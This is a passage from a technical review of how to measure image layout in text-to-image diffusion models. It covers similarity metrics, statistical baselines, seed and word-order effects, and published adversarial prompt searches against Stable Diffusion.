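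DreamSim, a newer measure, is meant to fill the gap between LPIPS and CLIP. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) describes it as capturing mid-level differences, including layout and pose, after fine-tuning on human judgements of synthetic images. That makes it more suitable than the other two, but it combines layout, pose and content in one number, so a large distance could mean that the horse moved or that it became a cow.

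Self-similarity separates structure from appearance more directly. Tumanyan, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2022), in *Splicing ViT Features for Semantic Appearance Transfer*, take a vision transformer called DINO-ViT, which divides an image into patches and computes a key vector k for each. They then record how similar every patch is to every other patch, and compare the two tables of similarities:

Sᵢⱼ = cos(kᵢ, kⱼ)

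structure distance = ‖ S(A) − S(B) ‖

The distance between two tables is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Suppose an image has four patches, one showing a horse and three showing grass, with a similarity of 1 between grass patches and 0 between horse and grass. If a cow replaces the horse in the same patch, the table stays the same and the distance is 0. If the horse moves to another patch, eight of the sixteen entries change by 1 and the distance is √8, or about 2.8.

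The toy example also shows two weaknesses. The distance is √8 whether the horse moves to the next patch or the far corner. And if the horse, cow and grass in a picture are all equally unlike one another, swapping the horse and cow doesn't change the table. Real keys carry more information, but measuring position and left-right order separately is still safer.

Tumanyan and colleagues also looked for images that reproduced a picture's single global vector in DINO-ViT. Repeated runs gave images that had much the same appearance but with parts stretched, deformed or flipped. Comparing global vectors could therefore miss such changes, and CLIP's results on the rotated photograph suggest that the problem isn't confined to DINO-ViT.

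Haque and colleagues devised SCSSIM, the score in the last row of the table. An algorithm cuts an image along the horizontal or vertical line that most reduces the colour variation within the pieces, then repeats this until it has made 64 cuts. The score depends on how well one image's cuts fit the other image. If the first image's cuts remove half as much variation from the second at every stage as the second's own cuts do, the similarity is exp(−5 · (ln 0.5)²), or about 0.09. Because the cuts depend on colour, recolouring the background could change the score even if every object stayed in place.

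The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two sets of images instead of two single ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, give it as

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁) + Tr(Σ₂) − 2 · Tr( (Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ )

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings of the two sets and the matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the embeddings vary. It serves mainly to judge whether generated images resemble real ones. Haque and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it has little bearing on composition.

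FID also needs far more images than a study of single prompts usually has. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the bias of the usual estimate is proportional to d²/n for n images and embeddings of length d. They cite an example with d = 2,048 where estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked distributions in the wrong order. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that the bias also depends on the generator, so it may differ between prompts too, even when both have the same number of images. Extrapolating to an infinite sample helps only partly when the sample is small. In tests on medical images, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) found that extrapolation from 150 images closed only 36 per cent of the gap to the full-sample value.

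### Comparing sets of images

Structural displacement is the distance between the structural outputs of two prompts, each sampled over many seeds. One image per prompt isn't enough to measure it, because structure also varies with the seed. Suppose that in an invented generator, the horizontal position of a rider follows a bell curve over seeds, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Two images of the same prompt then differ by 0.09 on average, and about 29 per cent of pairs differ by 0.12 or more. If the rider moves by 0.12 when both the prompt and the seed change, the new seed alone could easily account for it.

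For one descriptor, the simplest measure of displacement is the standardised mean shift:

shift = (mean₂ − mean₁) / s₁

Here mean₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation over the original prompt's images, and mean₂ is the mean for the other prompt. Cohen's d divides by a standard deviation pooled from both sets, which is less suitable here because an adversarial string may make the layout vary more as well as shift it. If the mean moves by 0.12 while the standard deviation rises from 0.08 to 0.20, the formula above gives 1.5, but Cohen's d gives 0.8.

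Lu and colleagues apply a similar subtraction to each patch of the image, but don't divide by a standard deviation. They score how strongly an object appears in the patch, average the scores over each set of images, and map the difference between the two averages. For instance, the map showed that BigGAN, an older generator, consistently drew electric guitars at about 45 degrees, while real photographs had more varied poses.

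A mean can stay the same when the layout changes. Suppose one prompt always puts the rider at 0.5, and another puts him at 0.3 in half the images and at 0.7 in the other half. Both means are 0.5. Energy distance detects the difference. In the form given by *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015), it is

D = 2 · E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where X and X′ are independent images of the first prompt, Y and Y′ are independent images of the second, and E stands for the average. Each image is represented by its descriptors. The formula takes the typical distance between the sets and subtracts the typical distances within them. In the example, the average distance is 0.2 between the sets, 0 within the first and 0.2 within the second, so D = 0.4 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.2. D is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

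Several descriptors can go into one vector, as long as each is first divided by its standard deviation for the original prompt. Otherwise a count ranging from 1 to 10 would outweigh a position ranging from 0 to 1. Including closely related descriptors, such as area and empty space, partly counts the same change twice. Another distance between images, such as LPIPS, can replace ‖X − Y‖, but *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance* (2025) warns that with some distances D no longer properly measures the difference between distributions.

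Energy distance is also biased in small samples. The usual estimate averages the within-set distances over all pairs, including each image paired with itself at distance 0, which makes the within-set averages too small. With 20 images per prompt and no real difference between the prompts, the estimate averages a tenth of the typical within-set distance. Leaving out the self-pairs removes the bias. To check whether the remaining distance could be due to chance, one can shuffle the prompt labels among the images a thousand times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones.

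### Four baselines

A displacement of 1.5 standard deviations is hard to interpret without knowing how much displacement other changes to the prompt would cause. Four comparisons help, and all should use the same generator, settings and number of images.

Running the same prompt with new seeds shows how much displacement occurs when the text hasn't changed, which controls for chance and for random errors in the detector. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) uses the same idea to evaluate similarity measures. It compares the distances between 10,000 pairs of crops from original textures with the distances between original and generated crops. A good measure should give smaller distances between the original crops, and DreamSim did so most consistently.

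A paraphrase controls for the effect of rewording, since almost any edit changes the embedding and may change the layout too. One paraphrase could be unusual by chance, so it is better to use several and report the range. If the adversarial string was the most effective of 500 candidates, a fair test should compare its displacement with both the largest and the average displacement from 500 paraphrases.

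A plain layout instruction, such as "the rider on the right of the picture", shows how far the generator moves things on request, which gives users a meaningful scale for judging the adversarial effect. It also tests the measurement, because if a clear instruction produces no measured displacement, either the generator didn't follow it or the descriptor can't detect the change. Lu and colleagues checked their content scores in a similar way by adding altered portraits to a set of faces. The scores rose as they added faces with make-up or a fringe, and stayed nearly constant when they added unmodified faces or ones altered with the neutral prompt "person".

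The last baseline is a random string of the same length as the adversarial one, in the same place in the prompt. It controls for the effect of gibberish in general, since any gibberish takes up positions in the text encoder and may draw attention away from the real words. The length should match in tokens as well as characters, because the encoder works with tokens and a rare ten-letter string can use more of them than a common word. If random strings move the rider as far as the optimised one does, the search has found nothing beyond the general effect of gibberish.

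### An invented example

Suppose someone runs these comparisons on the invented generator above, with enough images to ignore sampling error.

| Prompt | Mean position | Shift | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, new seeds | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Original with adversarial string | 0.62 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| Plain instruction | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

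The adversarial string moves the rider six times as far as the paraphrase, but only 60 per cent as far as the plain instruction. The string does change the structure, but a user could move the rider just as far by asking. This comparison covers only horizontal position, and the string might still shrink the rider or empty the background in ways the instruction doesn't.

A comparison with random strings could change the interpretation. If random strings of the same length moved the rider to 0.60 on average, most of the adversarial shift would come from adding any gibberish, and the search would account for only the last 0.02.

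### Small samples, unreliable judges and late choices

With 20 images per prompt, the difference between two means in this example has a standard error of 0.08 · √(2/20), or about 0.025. The paraphrase's true shift could plausibly lie between −0.03 and 0.07. The adversarial shift of 0.12 would be clearly different from zero, but the ratio of six between the two shifts would be almost meaningless because the paraphrase's shift is so uncertain. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the paraphrase's shift at the usual 5 per cent significance level would require about 250 images per prompt. Using the same seeds for both prompts reduces that number if the rider tends to appear in a similar place when the seed is the same.

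Detector errors are harder to deal with because generating more images won't remove them. In SANEval, a manual check of 24,012 detections found 96.58 per cent correct. But the check covered only the boxes the system returned, so it doesn't estimate how many objects the system missed. Suppose the adversarial string leaves the rider at 0.5 in 70 images out of 100 and pushes him to 0.9 in the other 30. The mean is 0.62. If the detector misses half of the riders near the edge, the mean over the remaining images is 0.57, which understates the displacement by about 40 per cent. Reporting the share of images without a detection would at least reveal the problem.

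The detector's results also depend on the object names it searches for. SANEval's average spatial score fell from 0.40 to 0.10 when Pramanik and colleagues stopped expanding object names with synonyms. A study that takes the object names from each prompt could therefore record a displacement merely because the paraphrase has "spaceman" where the original has "astronaut". It is better to use one list of names for every image.

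Language models that judge images introduce further errors. SANEval combines a detector with such models, and its scores have a correlation of only 0.222 with human ratings, or 0.104 if the average ratings are left unrounded. The human raters agreed well with one another, so disagreement among them is unlikely to explain the low correlation. Two older benchmarks had correlations close to zero. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Llama 4 in SANEval lowered the spatial scores of all six generators, but by different amounts, from 0.049 to 0.105. Imagen 4.0 Ultra's lead over Imagen 4.0 shrank from 0.086 to 0.031. Both sides of a comparison therefore need the same judge, but this doesn't cancel all of the judge's bias.

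Choosing a descriptor after seeing the images can also produce a false effect. A researcher who notices that the horizon seems lower, and then measures it, may find a significant difference that arose by chance. If a researcher tests 20 independent descriptors at the 5 per cent level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Researchers can address this by registering the descriptors before generating the images. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) specified CLIP similarity and DreamSim in advance as measures of image similarity, and got similar results from both.

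Exploration is still useful, because nobody can predict every way a strange prompt might rearrange a picture. A researcher can look at the images from half of the seeds, choose a descriptor, and then measure it on the other half. Likewise, if a search picked the adversarial string because it moved the rider under 20 particular seeds, its effect will be exaggerated on those seeds, so the displacement has to be measured on new ones.

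## How a prompt sets the layout

The seed and the prompt's wording affect an image's arrangement mostly in the first few denoising steps, so a change of wording must take effect in those steps to move anything large.

### Why the arrangement comes first

The network learned to separate pictures from noise, and generation begins at the noisiest levels. Heavy noise completely hides fine detail such as hair or grass, but broad areas of light and dark still show through faintly because they are much stronger than fine detail in ordinary pictures. At the noisiest levels, the network can therefore learn to predict little except these broad areas.

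Flow-matching models such as FLUX.1-dev mix picture and noise in a simple way:

x(σ) = (1 − σ) · x₀ + σ · ε

Here x₀ is the picture's grid, ε is the noise, and σ runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished picture). Suppose a coarse pattern is ten times as strong as the noise, and a fine pattern is only as strong as the noise. The coarse pattern matches the noise in the mixture when 10 · (1 − σ) = σ, which gives σ = 0.91, so it emerges when the mixture is still about nine-tenths noise. The fine pattern doesn't match the noise until σ = 0.5.

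In *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this order in large current generators. At each step they took the network's estimate of the finished picture, split it into five bands from coarsest to finest, and compared each band with the same band of the final image. In FLUX.1-dev, the two coarsest bands reached a similarity of 0.5 while σ was above 0.95, the next two while it was above 0.9, and the finest only after it fell below 0.87. In one example, a woman's pose and hat were in place when σ was about 0.97, and the orb in her hand had appeared by about 0.9. Across images generated from a single prompt, the coarsest patterns have 100 to 1,000 times the variance of the finest, which fits the explanation above.

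*Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) derived the early part of the generation process from only the mean and covariance of the training data. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) found that in Stable Diffusion, the attention map for a word already shows the outline of the object it names in the early steps.

The number of steps it takes to set the layout depends on the model. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) measured the DreamSim distance between the estimate at each step and the final image. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) needed about 30 per cent of its steps to reach the structure that its distilled versions, which are trained to imitate it in a few steps, had after one. The estimates can still change afterwards. When the prompt was for a dog and a cat on a sofa, an intermediate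 estimate contained a cat's face, but the final image had only the dog.

With very few steps, the first step has to set most of the layout. The astronaut was still there when the schedule was cut from 50 steps to 15, but FLUX.1-dev's default four-step schedule crosses the whole range above 0.9 in a single step. The result can show a different person in a different layout from the 50-step image made from the same noise. When Duan and colleagues gave few-step runs the state that the 50-step run had reached near 0.9, the distance between their images and the 50-step image fell by 25 to 52 per cent.

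The evidence so far is mostly about timing, but Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened directly in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*. They started with a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium whose images varied too little between seeds. They used the original model for the first step's share of the denoising and left the last three steps unchanged. The diversity score rose from 0.214 to 0.312, which was 91 per cent of the gain from replacing further steps as well. Most of the variation between seeds therefore depends on the first step, at least in this model. The score compares whole-image embeddings, so some of that variation will be in content rather than layout.

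### What the starting noise contributes

A small, coarse part of the starting noise determines nearly all of an image's composition. Duan and colleagues split the noise into the averages of its 2 by 2 blocks, which are a quarter as many as the numbers in the grid, and the fine noise that remained. They then redrew one part and kept the other. When they redrew the fine noise, the part of the early estimates that differs from seed to seed kept a similarity of 0.86 to 0.98 with the original run in all four models. When they redrew the block averages, the similarity was within 0.04 of zero and the original composition was lost.

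To see what a seed contributes across prompts, one can hold the noise fixed and change the text. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, did this with 20,000 starting noises and 25 prompts, each describing one object, such as a bear, an apple or a stop sign. For each noise they measured how much the object's position varied across prompts:

spread = ½ · [ Var(x) + Var(y) ]

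where x and y are the coordinates of the centre of the object's box. For the five prompts about a sports ball, nearly 10 per cent of the noises had a spread close to zero, meaning that the ball appeared in almost the same place every time. The cause seems to be particular patches of noise. When Ban and colleagues copied such a patch into another noise, an object often appeared at the new location.

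Patches in the starting noise influence where an object appears much more than what it is. Ban and colleagues trained a detector to predict object positions from this noise alone. It got 0.333 on the standard detection score when it only had to locate objects, but 0.091 when it also had to name them. The same patch could produce a bear or a baseball glove, depending on the prompt.

A seed can also affect whether a generator draws the right number of things. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects, varying the kind of object and the background. In 64 images from each of eight seeds, the objects tended to occupy different areas depending on the seed. In a larger test of five seeds, with 480 images per seed, four seeds gave the correct count in 28.3 to 31.9 per cent of images,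 a difference that chance could explain. The fifth was clearly better, at 41.0 per cent, and on kinds of objects outside the first test it scored 38.3 per cent against 17.5 for the worst seed. One of the arrangements that helped was a grid of four, which leaves room for each object.

A seed that suits one prompt may not suit another. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) scored images with a model of human preferences and reports very little correlation between the scores the same starting noise received for different prompts. This can be true alongside the earlier finding, since a grid of four suits a prompt for four apples but not one for a portrait. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) also supports this. It adjusted starting noises to suit particular prompts, and the coarse part of the adjustment acted as a layout that differed from prompt to prompt.

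### The seed against the wording

Whether the seed or the prompt matters more depends on which words change. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 prompts and changed either one style term or the seed. The median LPIPS distance from the original image was about 0.4 after changing the style term and 0.7 after changing the seed. But terms such as "oil painting" don't specify a new arrangement, and LPIPS is sensitive to texture, so the comparison is weak evidence about layout.

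A fairer test uses text and noise that favour opposite positions. Ban and colleagues combined prompts that placed an object "on the right side" with three noises, one favouring the right, one the left, and one neither side clearly. The table gives percentages of images.

| Position favoured by the noise | Object on the right | Object on the left | Objects on both sides | Hard to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
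| Right | 63.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 23.9 |
| Left | 35.0 | 32.5 | 8.8 | 23.7 |
| None in particular | 25.0 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 53.7 |

Among images with a single object clearly on one side, 91 per cent matched the prompt when the noise favoured the requested side, but only 52 per cent did when it favoured the other side, so the noise could almost completely cancel a plain instruction. However, each row comes from one noise sample, and the first two were extreme cases, so an ordinary seed would probably interfere less. The models were also older, and GPT-Image-2's accuracy with the white circle suggests that some newer systems follow such instructions much more reliably.

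*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that the same prompt and seed can produce different images on graphics processors if the image is generated in a batch with others or on a different type of processor. In the common 16-bit format, every image from the diffusion models changed, though they stayed close to the images made alone, with a similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. Experiments of this kind rely on the seed to fix the noise and everything after it, so a comparison between two prompts should use the same hardware and batch composition for both.

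### Word order as an unintended layout instruction

The prompt "a cat is standing and a dog is standing" does not specify position. If word order had no effect, the cat would be on the left about half the time. *Order Is Not Layout* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens. Its benchmark combines 138 people, animals and objects with 172 actions or states to make 4,300 cases, of which 2,100 are for generating images from text and 2,200 are for editing existing images.

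The main test uses 1,700 neutral prompts that each name two entities. A vision-language model checks that both are present and clearly side by side, then records which is on the left. The homogenisation score is

score = 100 · |L − R| / (L + R)

where L and R are the numbers of valid images with the first-named entity on the left and on the right. The bars mean that the direction drops out, so a generator that always put the first entity on the right would also score 100. In practice the generators put it on the left, and the score converts to a percentage of valid images as (100 + score)/2.

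In another 400 cases, the entities have a correct left-to-right order, like the 9 and the 3 on a clock face. Each case has two versions, one naming the entities in that order and one reversing them.

| Model | Homogenisation score | First-named entity on the left | Accuracy, order matches layout | Accuracy, order contradicts layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 52.6 | 76.3% | 83.3% | 23.6% |
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4 | 85.2% | 87.7% | 18.2% |
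| Kling-v2 | 77.2 | 88.6% | 93.6% | 14.1% |
| Nano Banana | 81.0 | 90.5% | 93.2% | 17.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 84.2 | 92.1% | 84.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-Image | 86.4 | 93.2% | 79.5% | 15.3% |
| Midjourney v7 | 86.8 | 93.4% | 90.2% | 21.7% |
| FLUX-dev | 88.8 | 94.4% | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 91.6 | 95.8% | 81.8% | 28.2% |

The high accuracies in the fourth column are misleading on their own. A generator with no information about clocks that put the first-named entity on the left 90 per cent of the time would score 90 per cent when the word order matched the real layout and 10 per cent when it didn't, for an average of 50. The real averages range from 47.4 per cent for GPT-Image to 56.0 for Midjourney v7. The results therefore come almost entirely from word order rather than from anything the generators have learned about how things are really arranged.

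The cases may be harder than a random selection of conventions, because the language models that proposed them had instructions to look for prompts that would cause this error, though people checked every pair. Zhang and colleagues also show prompts that state the sides, including "A knife on the right and a fork on the left on a plate", where the image still had them the wrong way round. They don't report how often this happens.

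Word order matters less when a model edits an existing picture. The eight models that could edit pictures got 73.5 to 96.3 per cent of actions right when the prompt named the entities in their left-to-right order in the picture, and 62.2 to 91.9 per cent when it reversed that order.

### How far to trust the automated judge

The scores depend on the model that labels the images, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues compared its labels with those of human experts on 2,400 outputs, using Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

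κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The judge and the experts gave the same label to 2,170 outputs, so observed agreement is pₒ = 0.904. Given how often each used the three labels, chance agreement would be pₑ = 0.492. That gives κ = 0.412/0.508 = 0.81, which is good agreement.

The remaining errors do bias the score, though. On the sample from the neutral prompts, the homogenisation score was 90.3 with human labels and 94.2 with the judge's, so the judge overstated the share of first-named entities on the left by about two percentage points. With llava-critic-r1-7b as the judge, which had a kappa of 0.47, the score for the same images would have been much further off, at 54.9.

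### What swapping two nouns does

FLUX-dev's score of 88.8 means that the first-named entity is on the left in 94.4 per cent of valid images. If both orders behave alike, changing "a cat and a dog" to "a dog and a cat" lowers the share of valid images with the cat on the left from 94.4 to 5.6 per cent. That assumption holds fairly well in a separate experiment on the same model, where Zhang and colleagues report scores of 89.9 for one order and 85.0 for the other. With those scores, the swap would lower the share with a given entity on the left from about 95 to 7.5 per cent.

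The swap, a harmless edit, therefore covers most of the range of this variable. Even a perfect adversarial string could only lower the cat's figure from 94.4 per cent to zero, and the swap already lowers it by 88.8 points. In SDXL the swap achieves 52.6 of a possible 76.3 points, so an adversarial string has more room to outdo it. These are averages over many pairs, and some pairs may respond less to word order.

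The two phrasings also mean the same thing, so swapping the nouns is a paraphrase. A study that uses left-right order as a descriptor has to include swapped nouns among its paraphrase baselines. Otherwise the baseline would look small, and an adversarial string that only changed the left-right order would look powerful.

Swapping two objects may change little else in the image. If the cat and the dog are about the same size, they can trade places while the boxes around them stay where they were, and the balance, the number of objects and the empty space need not change. The benchmark doesn't measure any of these. It also discards images in which one entity stands above or behind the other, so a prompt that stacked the two animals wouldn't change the score. An adversarial prompt may have much more room to change those variables than to change left-right order.

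### When word order takes effect

Zhang and colleagues also tested when word order matters during image generation. They chose 500 cases in which FLUX-dev had followed the word order, started each image with the original prompt, and swapped the two entities in the text partway through. They then counted how often the final layout followed the swapped order. The two rows give the two directions of the swap.

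| Direction of the swap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B first | 25.0% | 14.8% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| B first, then A first | 23.0% | 17.8% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Using the swapped prompt from the start changes the layout in all of these cases. Swapping at step 1 changes it in only about a quarter of them, and swapping at step 5 in about 2 per cent. This rate falls most at the first step, much as in the experiment on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

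This result comes from one model, and Zhang and colleagues don't state how many steps they used, so the step numbers can't be converted directly into a share of the process. Step 5 is a tenth of the way through a 50-step run but a quarter of the way through a 20-step run. Every case had also followed the word order to begin with, so their layouts may be more firmly set than average.

One of the two remedies relies on this timing. Generation starts from a neutral prompt such as "two people in a park" and switches to "a man and a woman in a park" after the arrangement has begun to form. On FLUX-dev, switching at step 2 worked best, reducing the homogenisation scores from 89.9 and 85.0 to 21.8 and 15.7. At those lower scores, the first-named entity would be on the left in roughly 60 per cent of images.

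The scores rise again if the switch comes later, reaching 39.1 and 41.6 at step 5. If word order only lost influence over time, they should have kept falling. By then, the picture may already contain two human shapes, and the model may have a default tendency that determines which one becomes the man. The score can't show whether that tendency is to follow word order, because it doesn't measure direction.

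### Where the habit comes from

Image generators probably learn to put the first-named thing on the left from captions on the web. Zhang and colleagues searched two public collections for pictures of two things side by side whose captions name both. The thing named first was on the left in 89.2 per cent of 23,020 pairs from LAION-2B-en-aesthetic and 87.2 per cent of 10,150 pairs from DataComp-Large. People who write captions in English apparently tend to describe a picture from left to right.

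A generator that reproduced the LAION rate exactly would have a homogenisation score of 78.4. Six of the nine models score higher, so they seem to exaggerate the pattern, perhaps because guidance narrows the range of results. The comparison is loose because the two collections are only proxies for each model's training data. The same automated judge labelled the web photographs, but its labels were checked against human labels only on generated images.

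Retraining gives stronger evidence that the captions are responsible. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX-dev and Qwen-Image on 2,000 captioned pictures, adding a mirrored copy of each under the same caption so that word order no longer predicted position. FLUX-dev's score fell from 88.8 to 47.4 and Qwen-Image's from 91.6 to 50.8. Human ratings of overall quality, on a scale of 1 to 7, rose slightly for both. After retraining, FLUX-dev would still put the first-named entity on the left in 73.7 per cent of images.

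The fine-tuned models also got better at layouts that contradict the word order. FLUX-dev's accuracy on these rose from 24.7 to 49.3 per cent and Qwen-Image's from 28.2 to 57.7, while accuracy on layouts that match the word order rose by about three points in each. Mirrored pictures can't have taught the models which side of a clock the 9 is on, so presumably they had already learned some of this and word order had been overriding it.

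## Adversarial prompts found by search

A search algorithm tries thousands of edits to a prompt and keeps whichever has the largest effect, so it gives a better idea than swapping nouns by hand of how much a small change of wording can alter a generator's output. Researchers have published such searches since 2023, usually targeting some version of Stable Diffusion.

### What a search maximises

The aim, as Truong and colleagues put it, is to maximise the adversarial effect while keeping the edited prompt close to the original. For an original prompt p, the search looks for the edited prompt p′ with the highest value of

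E[ ℓ( G(p′, z), p ) ], subject to d(p, p′) ≤ ξ

Here G(p′, z) is the image that the generator makes from p′ and the starting noise z. The function ℓ is large when the image fits the original request badly, d is the size of the edit, and ξ is the largest edit allowed. E is the average over seeds, estimated in practice from a handful of images.

The choice of ℓ and d matters a great deal. Many studies use an image classifier for ℓ, so an edit to "a photo of a cat" scores well if the classifier no longer finds a cat. For d, they can count the changed characters or compare the meanings of the two texts. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, sorts edits into changes to characters, changes to words and rewritten sentences. These categories are loose, since the survey counts a suffix of five meaningless characters as an added word.

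Making images for every candidate is slow. Some searches, like the character search described earlier, leave the generator out and look for the p′ with the lowest value of

cos( τ(p), τ(p′) )

where τ(p) is the text encoder's embedding of the prompt. This assumes that a large change in the embedding produces a large change in the image. The assumption is reasonable for a generator that gets all its information about the prompt from that encoder, but a distant embedding might still produce a similar picture, or a picture that differs only in style.

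All of these searches are untargeted, meaning that any departure from the request counts as success. A targeted search succeeds only if it produces a particular result, such as a car in place of the cat. Truong and colleagues also describe work on the reverse problem, which is to find a very different text that produces nearly the same image.

### What each kind of search needs

CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 3 × 10²³ possible suffixes of five tokens, and nobody can test them all.

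The encoder represents each token as a vector. A gradient-based search calculates how ℓ would change if each number in that vector moved slightly, and uses this gradient to decide what to try. But a slightly altered vector usually lies between tokens and doesn't correspond to anything a person could type. One solution is to optimise the vector freely and then take the nearest real token. Another is to use the gradient only to shortlist promising tokens and then test those. A third is to start with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and gradually concentrate the weight on one of them. All three methods require access to the model's weights, or just the encoder's weights if the score depends only on the embedding.

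A black-box search needs only the ability to submit prompts and look at the images. It works on commercial services in principle, but each image provides very little information, and the search may need tens of thousands of them.

Heuristic searches, such as genetic algorithms, keep the best candidate prompts so far, alter them at random, and test the results, without needing gradients. If they score candidates by embedding, they need only a copy of the text encoder. When a company keeps its encoder private, someone could still run the search on an open model and hope that the resulting prompt also works on the company's model.

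### The first searches

The simplest of the early attacks used only the text encoder. In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) changed a prompt by five characters, chosen with a greedy search, a genetic algorithm or gradients. They made 10 images for each of 20 prompts and measured content by using CLIP to score the images against the original sentence. In one example, the changed prompt gave images that had little to do with the bicycle in the original. A targeted version of the attack removed one chosen element of the scene.

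The average effect may be smaller than the examples suggest. In *CAHS-Attack*, Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on prompts for 1,000 kinds of object, with 50 images of each. The genetic version lowered the CLIP score from 0.279 to 0.257 on short prompts but left it at 0.318 on long ones. A rival's re-run isn't always a fair test, but the original 20 prompts were too few to establish the average effect.

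*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for four tokens that would make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a given class of object, without gradients or access to the generator's weights. The search proposed four vectors of 768 numbers each, replaced each vector with the nearest token, generated five images, and scored them by the probability an image classifier assigned to the target class. It then used the score to propose new vectors. The paper compares two methods of proposing them. Square Attack changes about a tenth of the numbers, chosen at random, and keeps any change that improves the score. TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far and searches a region around the best one, enlarging the region after successes and shrinking it after failures.

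With up to 5,000 prompts per class, TuRBO succeeded for 18.5 per cent of 400 classes and Square Attack for 1.5 per cent. A search succeeded if the classifier ranked the target class first for most of the five images. These rates are surprisingly low, because this version of the task allowed the search to use the class name, which a person would simply type. Such a search may fail because the generator is robust or because the search was weak.

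The success rate rose to 58.3 per cent when Maus and colleagues banned words related to the target, but they tested only 12 classes on which the search had already succeeded without the ban. The version closest to the general objective put four tokens in front of an ordinary request for a dog, a mountain or the ocean. With a doubled budget and related words still banned, TuRBO turned the picture into the target class in 25.0 per cent of cases, or 37.3 per cent for broader classes such as "aircraft". The classifier used to judge success measured only the content of the images.

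### "Stable Diffusion is Unstable"

In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) kept the name of the requested object in the prompt and used a gradient search to change or add other words. Their method, ATM, starts with a mixture of candidate words and gradually narrows it toward single words. Two penalties keep the text fluent and close in meaning to the original prompt. They tested ATM on 1,000 object classes, using short prompts ("A photo of" the object) and long descriptions written by GPT-4.

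| Prompts | Edits | Success | Similarity to the original text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | – | 1.00 | 18.51 |
| Short | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 | 29.21 |
| Short | ATM | 91.1% | 0.72 | 30.09 |
| Long | None | – | 1.00 | 17.95 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 | 24.16 |
| Long | ATM | 81.2% | 0.84 | 29.65 |

The search had a reported success rate of 91.1 per cent on short prompts and 81.2 per cent on long ones. On short prompts, random edits did nearly as well and moved the images almost as far from real photographs, as measured by FID. The search had a clear advantage on long prompts, but part of it may come from larger edits, since the random edits left the text more similar to the original.

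The penalties lowered the success rate. On long prompts, it was 91.3 per cent without them, but the similarity of the texts fell to 0.37. Increasing the number of search steps from 50 to 100 raised the success rate from 68.7 to 81.2 per cent, but at 150 steps it fell to 67.2 per cent.

An attack counted as a success if a CLIP-based classifier gave the image any label except the requested object. This standard is loose because many of the short edits add a second object to the request, and the classifier may name the added object even if the generator draws both. The table also gives no failure rate for unedited prompts, so we can't tell how many images the classifier would have mislabelled anyway. The study measured content, though only roughly, and overall image quality.

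Du and colleagues sorted the failures, which are more informative than the success rate, into three patterns. In some, an added noun displaces the requested subject completely. For example, when "peafowl" replaced "peak" at the end of a long description of a mountain, the mountain disappeared from the image. Du and colleagues attribute this to differences in how quickly subjects take shape. For 1,000 images of different classes, they compared the estimate at each denoising step with the finished picture, and some classes approached their final form much earlier than others. They infer that the faster subject sets the outline and leaves no room for the slower one. That fits what we know about early steps and layout, but the measurements show only that speeds differ. A test of the explanation would have to check whether the faster subject displaces the slower one across many pairs.

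In other failures, two subjects with similar rough shapes merge. A request for a silver salmon and a feather produced a feather with the outline of a salmon. To test whether the similar shapes caused this, Du and colleagues ran the first eight steps with a prompt for the salmon alone, then switched to one for the feather, and got much the same hybrid. When they switched to a prompt for a magician, no magician appeared.

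The remaining pattern depends on words with several meanings. Adding a ball to a request for a bat turns the animal into a baseball bat. This may not be a failure of the generator, because many people would read the phrase the same way.

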